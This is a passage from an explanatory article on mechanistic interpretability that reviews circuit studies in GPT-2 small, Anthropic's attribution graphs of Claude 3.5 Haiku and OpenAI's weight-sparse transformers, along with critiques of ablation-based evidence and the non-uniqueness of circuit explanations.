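The labels are based on more than attention patterns. For instance, Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

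They also found that the signal that a name is repeated mostly carries the position of the first "John", not the name itself. When they replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output from sentences with a different position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. So the circuit works partly by passing along a word's position, which is hard to guess from the model's answers.

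Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, and C is the circuit, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value over the contrasting sentences.

- **Faithfulness.** The gap between F(M) and F(C) should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness.** Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model should leave them with similar logit differences. This held when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes. But a search for the most damaging combinations found some that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
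- **Minimality.** Every head should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. Each changed the result by 1% or more of the original logit difference.

Completeness matters because a model may have more than one way to do the same job. If two separate groups of heads can each find the answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't predict that the model will still work without that group. For example, when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

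A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, although removing random heads exposed its gaps more easily. Faithfulness alone would therefore not have justified including those heads. (How one should remove a component is itself a matter of dispute, and the score can depend on it.)

The circuit is also incomplete because it contains only attention heads, and the model can't perform the task without the MLP layers after the first. Wang and colleagues left these layers running and did not explain them. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found heads that directly affected the output without attending to either name, so that model may use a more complex method.

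The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. Adding another mention of "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

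Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with earlier work on the circuit. But the task is a poor test of AI systems that search for circuits, because it is so well known that a system may recall the circuit from the original paper instead of discovering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the main classes of heads when asked, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

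### Attribution graphs

An attention head can play many unrelated roles, which makes it a crude unit of analysis. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that explains a model's next token on a single prompt with an attribution graph, which uses learned features as nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

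The method begins with a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for the MLP neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

output of MLP layer L ≈ sum of aₛ × d(s, L) over all features s in layers up to L

Here aₛ is the feature's activation, and d(s, L) is the vector it adds at layer L. Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the graph, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features that pass the same information along. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

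The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. For each prompt they studied, the researchers therefore fixed the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model and added error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

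With these quantities fixed, the effects of active features on one another simply add up:

edge from s to t = aₛ × w(s, t)

input to feature t = sum of all edges into t

The weight w(s, t) combines all the direct paths from s to t on that prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with related roles by hand.

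The best-known graph is for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Arora and colleagues later studied using neurons. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate others that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features both promote "Austin". A more direct path also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

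Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but had little effect on "Texas". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California.

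For addition, the method revealed separate paths for the approximate total and the last digit. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place but kept the same tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

These interventions are coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and often chose the layers where the change had the most effect. The way they made the change guaranteed some of the effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's answer. In a broader test on pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. But when Ameisen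 and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its corrected replacement, the results diverged more with each layer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave out

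Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't explain why information moves from one position to another. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. A graph of indirect object identification would have the same weakness, since the main question there is why the name movers attend to "Mary".

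*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention patterns, in terms of interactions between features, to the graphs. This addresses the omission, but OpenAI researchers who later reviewed the method say it doesn't usually produce a simple circuit, because many attention heads share the computation.

Error nodes are another gap because the graph doesn't explain where their values come from. When a user deliberately garbled the spelling of a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause. The transcoder is likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs like this one.

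A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can be important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. Explaining why the model invents a fact may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to suspect that those features matter.

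Finally, the features may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping features by hand works around this within one prompt but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same circuit.

### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the search for better units by training networks with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual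 stream, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task.

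One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer fire. One detects a quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
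3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

This is close to a complete explanation of the task, and unlike an attribution graph, it includes why the attention head attends to the tokens it does. But the neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, most of which aren't used to close quotations. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

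*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which was not true of an ordinary model used as a control.

Making a network of a given size sparser worsens its predictions. A wider network can recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best dense ones.

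Sparse models could still help explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

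### Predictions that behaviour alone would not suggest

The best argument for circuits comes from another of Gao and colleagues' tasks, in which the model must close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is inside another list. In the circuit, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough. This is slightly different from counting the open brackets, which is how one might describe the model's behaviour.

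Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. With 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model is right in both cases. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model would mistake it for a flat one. In a text of 12 tokens, a stray opening bracket in a comment would cause the opposite mistake by raising a flat list's average from 0.08 to 0.17.

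Gao and colleagues found both errors in the complete sparse model, not just in the isolated circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This shared failure is some evidence that different networks learn similar circuits, although different mechanisms could also cause it.

Knowing the circuit lets a researcher predict that long lists will cause errors and explain how. Someone testing the model without that knowledge could have found the same weakness, but only after suspecting that length mattered. The researcher can also predict from the circuit which internal quantity should shrink as the list grows, and the errors followed that quantity closely.

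A model that works out the state and a model that has memorised every city's state capital could give identical answers to every question, so no collection of prompts and answers could tell them apart. The "Sacramento" experiment can, because the two models would respond differently when a researcher replaces the representation of Texas with that of California. The interventions on 36 + 59 similarly separate two processes that normally combine to give one answer. Interventions like these have a real advantage over a behavioural description for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour or to know whether a right answer came from sound reasoning.

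### How large a model can researchers trace?

In 2022, work on the indirect object circuit was a rare attempt to explain a natural behaviour from input to output, in a model that was small even for its time. By March 2025, researchers had made attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released the previous October. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making these graphs for popular open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

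The explanations of the larger models were narrower. Wang and colleagues' circuit covers a family of sentences, while each graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku covers one prompt. The fixed connections between features could in principle be used to describe what happens on every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to understand, partly because of interference weights. When they kept only the features active on two-digit sums, most of the remaining connections made sense.

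Even after pruning, the graph for one prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits even with their method, and say people may need automated tools to understand them. They also say that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

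## What removing and swapping parts can show

Most of the evidence for circuits comes from experiments that change a component and measure the effect on the output. A change in the output shows that the component matters, at least in the altered network. It doesn't show what the component does, and removing an important component can have no visible effect.

### Two components and one output

Suppose a network's input is 0 or 1, and components A and B each copy it. In one version of the network, the output is 1 if A or B is 1. In another, it is 1 only if both are. Both versions reproduce their input, so nobody could distinguish them by their behaviour alone.

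If the input is 1 and a researcher removes A by setting it to 0, the OR network still outputs 1 because B is intact. Removing only B also changes nothing. Both components therefore look useless, although removing them together would change the output to 0. In the AND network, removing either component changes the output to 0, so a researcher who tested only one would think it was solely responsible.

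The results differ if the input is 0 and the researcher gives A the value it would have on an input of 1.

| How the output depends on A and B | Input 1, A changed to 0 | Input 0, A changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | stays 1 | changes to 1 |
| A and B | changes to 0 | stays 0 |
| A alone | changes to 0 | changes to 1 |

The two experiments together distinguish all three networks. Either one alone confuses sole responsibility with one of the other cases.

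In a larger network, researchers don't know in advance which components to test together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If any one of three heads is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher could remove each pair in turn and still see no effect.

Neuroscientists have found this kind of redundancy in mice. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a motor area whose activity predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, its activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period before the movement.

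### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, built from a complete map of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and removed transistors one at a time to check whether each game would still start.

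Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and their apparent link to one game would probably not extend to other games.

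Jonas and Kording had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor, so the problem was not a lack of data. The same problem could arise in interpretability, even though researchers can read and change every variable.

The study leaves open whether better experiments would work. A video game uses many of the chip's operations at once, and Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to isolating one operation. For example, the prompts for indirect object identification differ from their comparison sentences only in the names. Researchers can also replace a value with a chosen one instead of destroying it, which distinguished OR from AND. But Jonas and Kording recognised the Donkey Kong transistor as a mistake because they already knew how the chip worked,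 and nobody understands a large language model that well.

### When the rest of the network compensates

A component of a transformer can affect a token's score in two ways. Part of the vector that it adds to the residual stream counts directly towards the score, which is its direct effect. Later components also read the vector and may change their own contributions in response. The total effect includes both. Researchers measure it by removing the component and letting everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the two:

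self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the component's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network has made up for three fifths of the lost 0.5.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when one layer of a language model is removed. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays. They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect on the output, because later layers would also lose information they needed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. Compensation was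 strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

Some of this compensation happens without another component taking over from the removed one. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

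Rushing and Nanda found an even simpler cause. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later component responds,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

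Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling has offset more than half of the expected loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Researchers also found self-repair when they removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score. Researchers therefore can't correct their results by assuming a fixed amount of compensation.

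Models aren't ablated during normal use, so it is puzzling that they compensate for ablation. One possible explanation that Rushing and Nanda discuss is that several heads can do the same task, and the earliest one signals that the task is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small fit this idea, since they copy names in some other texts. But models don't seem to compensate at all when some kinds of head are removed.

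Researchers can often find a circuit despite partial self-repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect. Misclassification is more likely for components near the cut-off and for those on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete. For example, removing the name mover heads reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%.

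An intervention can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden change disturbs other regions that can function without the silenced one.

### What to put in a removed component's place

Later components need input, so a researcher who removes a component has to replace its output. Zeros are the simplest choice, but they can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. The component's average output over comparison prompts, or its output on one such prompt, usually keeps the network closer to its normal state. Both replacements also preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as their grammar.

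*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested how much such choices matter for the indirect object circuit. The circuit's published faithfulness of 87% came from replacing whole heads with their averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is a problem for the circuit because Wang and colleagues had described it in terms of connections. The score fell when token positions were ignored. It also fell when values from single comparison prompts were used instead of averages, although this difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.

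The score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, the result is (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score without matching the model on many prompts.

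There isn't always one correct way to remove a component, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token. Setting it to zero destroys this information and breaks the program, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same on every input, so by this second test the connection doesn't belong. Which result is right depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

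The choice of ablation method also affected the evaluation of automated search methods. Earlier researchers ran three search methods using replacement values from other inputs, but compared the results with the circuit that would be correct if the replacement values were zeros. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both and scored individual connections, all three methods found the correct circuit. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. Of seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed, no two used exactly the same ablation method.

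### Published circuits under formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
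- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits, two from compiled transformers and four from trained ones. The tasks for the four circuits from trained transformers were to continue a repeated sequence (induction), name the next variable in a Python function's documentation (docstring), identify the indirect object, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year (greater-than). The last two circuits are in GPT-2 small.

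| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, without making either much less faithful. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the original researchers had found connections that matter for these tasks.

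The equivalence test is very strict because it measures how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was 1% worse on every prompt would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

### Swapping a single direction

If features are directions in activation space, a researcher may want to swap one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction v of length 1, the formula is

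new activation = old activation + (v · other activation − v · old activation) × v

where the other activation comes from a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a swap can have exactly the expected effect even if the network doesn't normally use the direction.

In their simplest example, a network takes a number x and computes

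h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero. Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between them. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. Replacing the first set's component along v with the second's gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap makes v look as if it carries x because it uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which no input does.

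Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction for the position of a name, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the indirect object circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, and they don't reject the method altogether. Their result may explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model by editing a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

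To test whether a direction is misleading, Makelov and colleagues split it into the part that can affect later computation and the part that can't, then swap along the first part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, they call the direction an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this test can reject the right direction. In the small network, the right direction is (0, 0, 1), which is h₃. The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

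This calculation leaves the part at its original length of 0.45. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1. With that rescaling, the swap gives 5, so h₃ passes the check. But the misleading direction also passes, so this network is too simple to show whether the check works.

The objection to the GPT-2 results is stronger. Swapping the directions in MLP layers changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues had found a success rate of about 85% in a study of another model, and they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the swap moved the scores of the two names, which can reveal a change too small to alter the answer.

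Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because these directions reflect how the network's representations are actually arranged. That is fair if the goal is to control a network, but the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs on any input, which is still a problem if the goal is to explain the network's ordinary behaviour.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass.

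*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a deeper form. Many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders do this, as do some searches for circuits and some methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm. The recommended remedy is an explicit null hypothesis. Researchers apply the whole method to random versions of the network as well as to the trained one, and compute

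p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With only 20 random networks, p can be as low as 1/21, or 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

One test used probes to judge from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were distinguishable from those of the same layer in 100 random versions of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from their random counterparts. The test measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it comes from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

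A third test shows that the choice of random network matters as much as the choice of ablation. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. For comparison, they randomised the model's blocks but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random blocks reduced this to 38% by the last layer, and the trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they would have credited the later layers with information that the trained embeddings already contained.

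These tests evaluated probes, but the same procedure would work for a circuit, with faithfulness as the score. It would test something different from Shi and colleagues' comparison, in which the random circuits all came from the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls outperforming a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all meet it.

### Better controls

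Each of these criticisms suggests a control:

- Remove components in groups as well as singly, and swap values in both directions between a pair of prompts.
- Measure the effect once with later components and the final rescaling held fixed, and once with both free to respond.
- State what replaced the removed activations, test the exact connections in the proposed circuit, and report the spread of scores over prompts.
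- After swapping a direction, check whether ordinary inputs ever produce a similar state.
- Apply the whole method to random networks, where it should find nothing, and to a network with a known mechanism, where it should find that mechanism.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used several such controls to investigate whether models process rare and common tokens differently. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They divided tokens into four frequency bands, added a mixed set, and ran an automated circuit search three times on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Someone comparing only the diagrams would have concluded that the models had separate mechanisms for rare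 and common tokens.

The researchers then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections found in only one band generally helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between rare and common tokens also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself.

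A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. With one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and with another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components, and the same search and tests detected the difference.

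The scoring method also mattered. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Compared with keeping only the selected connections, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Even with the stricter method, the study could not rule out that different features within the same attention head or MLP layer process rare and common tokens separately, because its circuits included only connections between whole components.

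## When many different circuits explain the same behaviour

Several different circuits for the same behaviour can each pass every test that researchers apply. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, treat this as a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics. They count two explanations as incompatible if both cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

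Researchers can search for an explanation in two orders. In "where then what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. In "what then where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its variables. To test a match, they replace a variable's value with its value from another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two outputs still match. The interchange score is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

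### One small network, thousands of explanations

Even a single circuit can have more than one reading. The following network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1)

output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose we count h₁ as on when it is at least 1, and h₂ as on when it is at least 3. Then h₁ computes "a or b", h₂ computes "a and b", and the output is 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. But we could also count h₁ as on when it is at least 2, and h₂ as on when it is at least 1. Then h₁ computes "a and b", h₂ computes "a or b", and the output is 1 when h₂ is on and h₁ is off. Both readings give the correct output for all four inputs.

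We can test the two readings of h₁ by swapping in its value from a different input. If both inputs are 0 and we give h₁ the value it has when both are 1, the output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6. The output should be 1 if h₁ means "or" and 0 if it means "and". If we count any output above ½ as 1, the network behaves as if h₁ means "or". The same is true for the other five mismatched pairs of values for h₁ and h₂.

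Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations on XOR inputs. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Swaps might rule out some of these readings, as in the example above.

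Searching in the other order does involve swaps, but it didn't give a unique answer either. There are 56 ways to build XOR from "and", "or" and "not" within the depth Méloux and colleagues allowed. They tested only two of these on this network and found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons with a perfect interchange score, not counting mappings contained in larger ones. Each algorithm had at least one perfect mapping, so even this stricter test couldn't determine which one the network used.

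Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, in which case the count would overstate the number of different explanations. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and the search ignored any gate that several neurons compute together.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

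Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. A network that has to compute more gates presumably has less spare capacity for alternative ways of computing each one. Language models are very large but also learn a great many tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger in them.

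### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small on purpose. They gave each connection a trainable score that sets the probability of keeping it. They then adjusted the scores until a small set of connections could identify the indirect object with every other connection set to zero. The objective also favoured sets whose removal left the rest of the network unable to do the task. After finding one such subgraph, they searched again with an added penalty:

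overlap penalty = (sum of the keeping probabilities of the earlier subgraph's connections) / (number of connections in the network)

This produced two subgraphs with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, or 4.1%. The network has 32,491 connections if we count the inputs that determine where a head attends separately from the input that determines what it copies. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46, so the subgraphs overlap very little, but about twice as much as expected by chance.

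The penalty is not the main reason the subgraphs differ. In 20 searches with it, only 11 connections appeared in every subgraph. In 20 searches without it, which started from different random points, the number was still only 20.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time during normal operation, but their own controls cast doubt on this. When they removed the 1,158 connections of one subgraph from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the other subgraph's 1,289 connections remained. A complete second mechanism should have kept working. Either the other subgraph depends on the 96 shared connections, or it works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

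The smallest subgraph they found raises the same doubt. On its own, it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to what one late attention head copies, and from that head to the output. The head gets no information about where to attend, so it must weight all the words so far equally. It is one of the negative name movers in the original indirect object circuit, which lower the score of the names they attend to. The subgraph may succeed simply because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more. In the intact model, the head attends selectively and usually lowers the score of the right answer.

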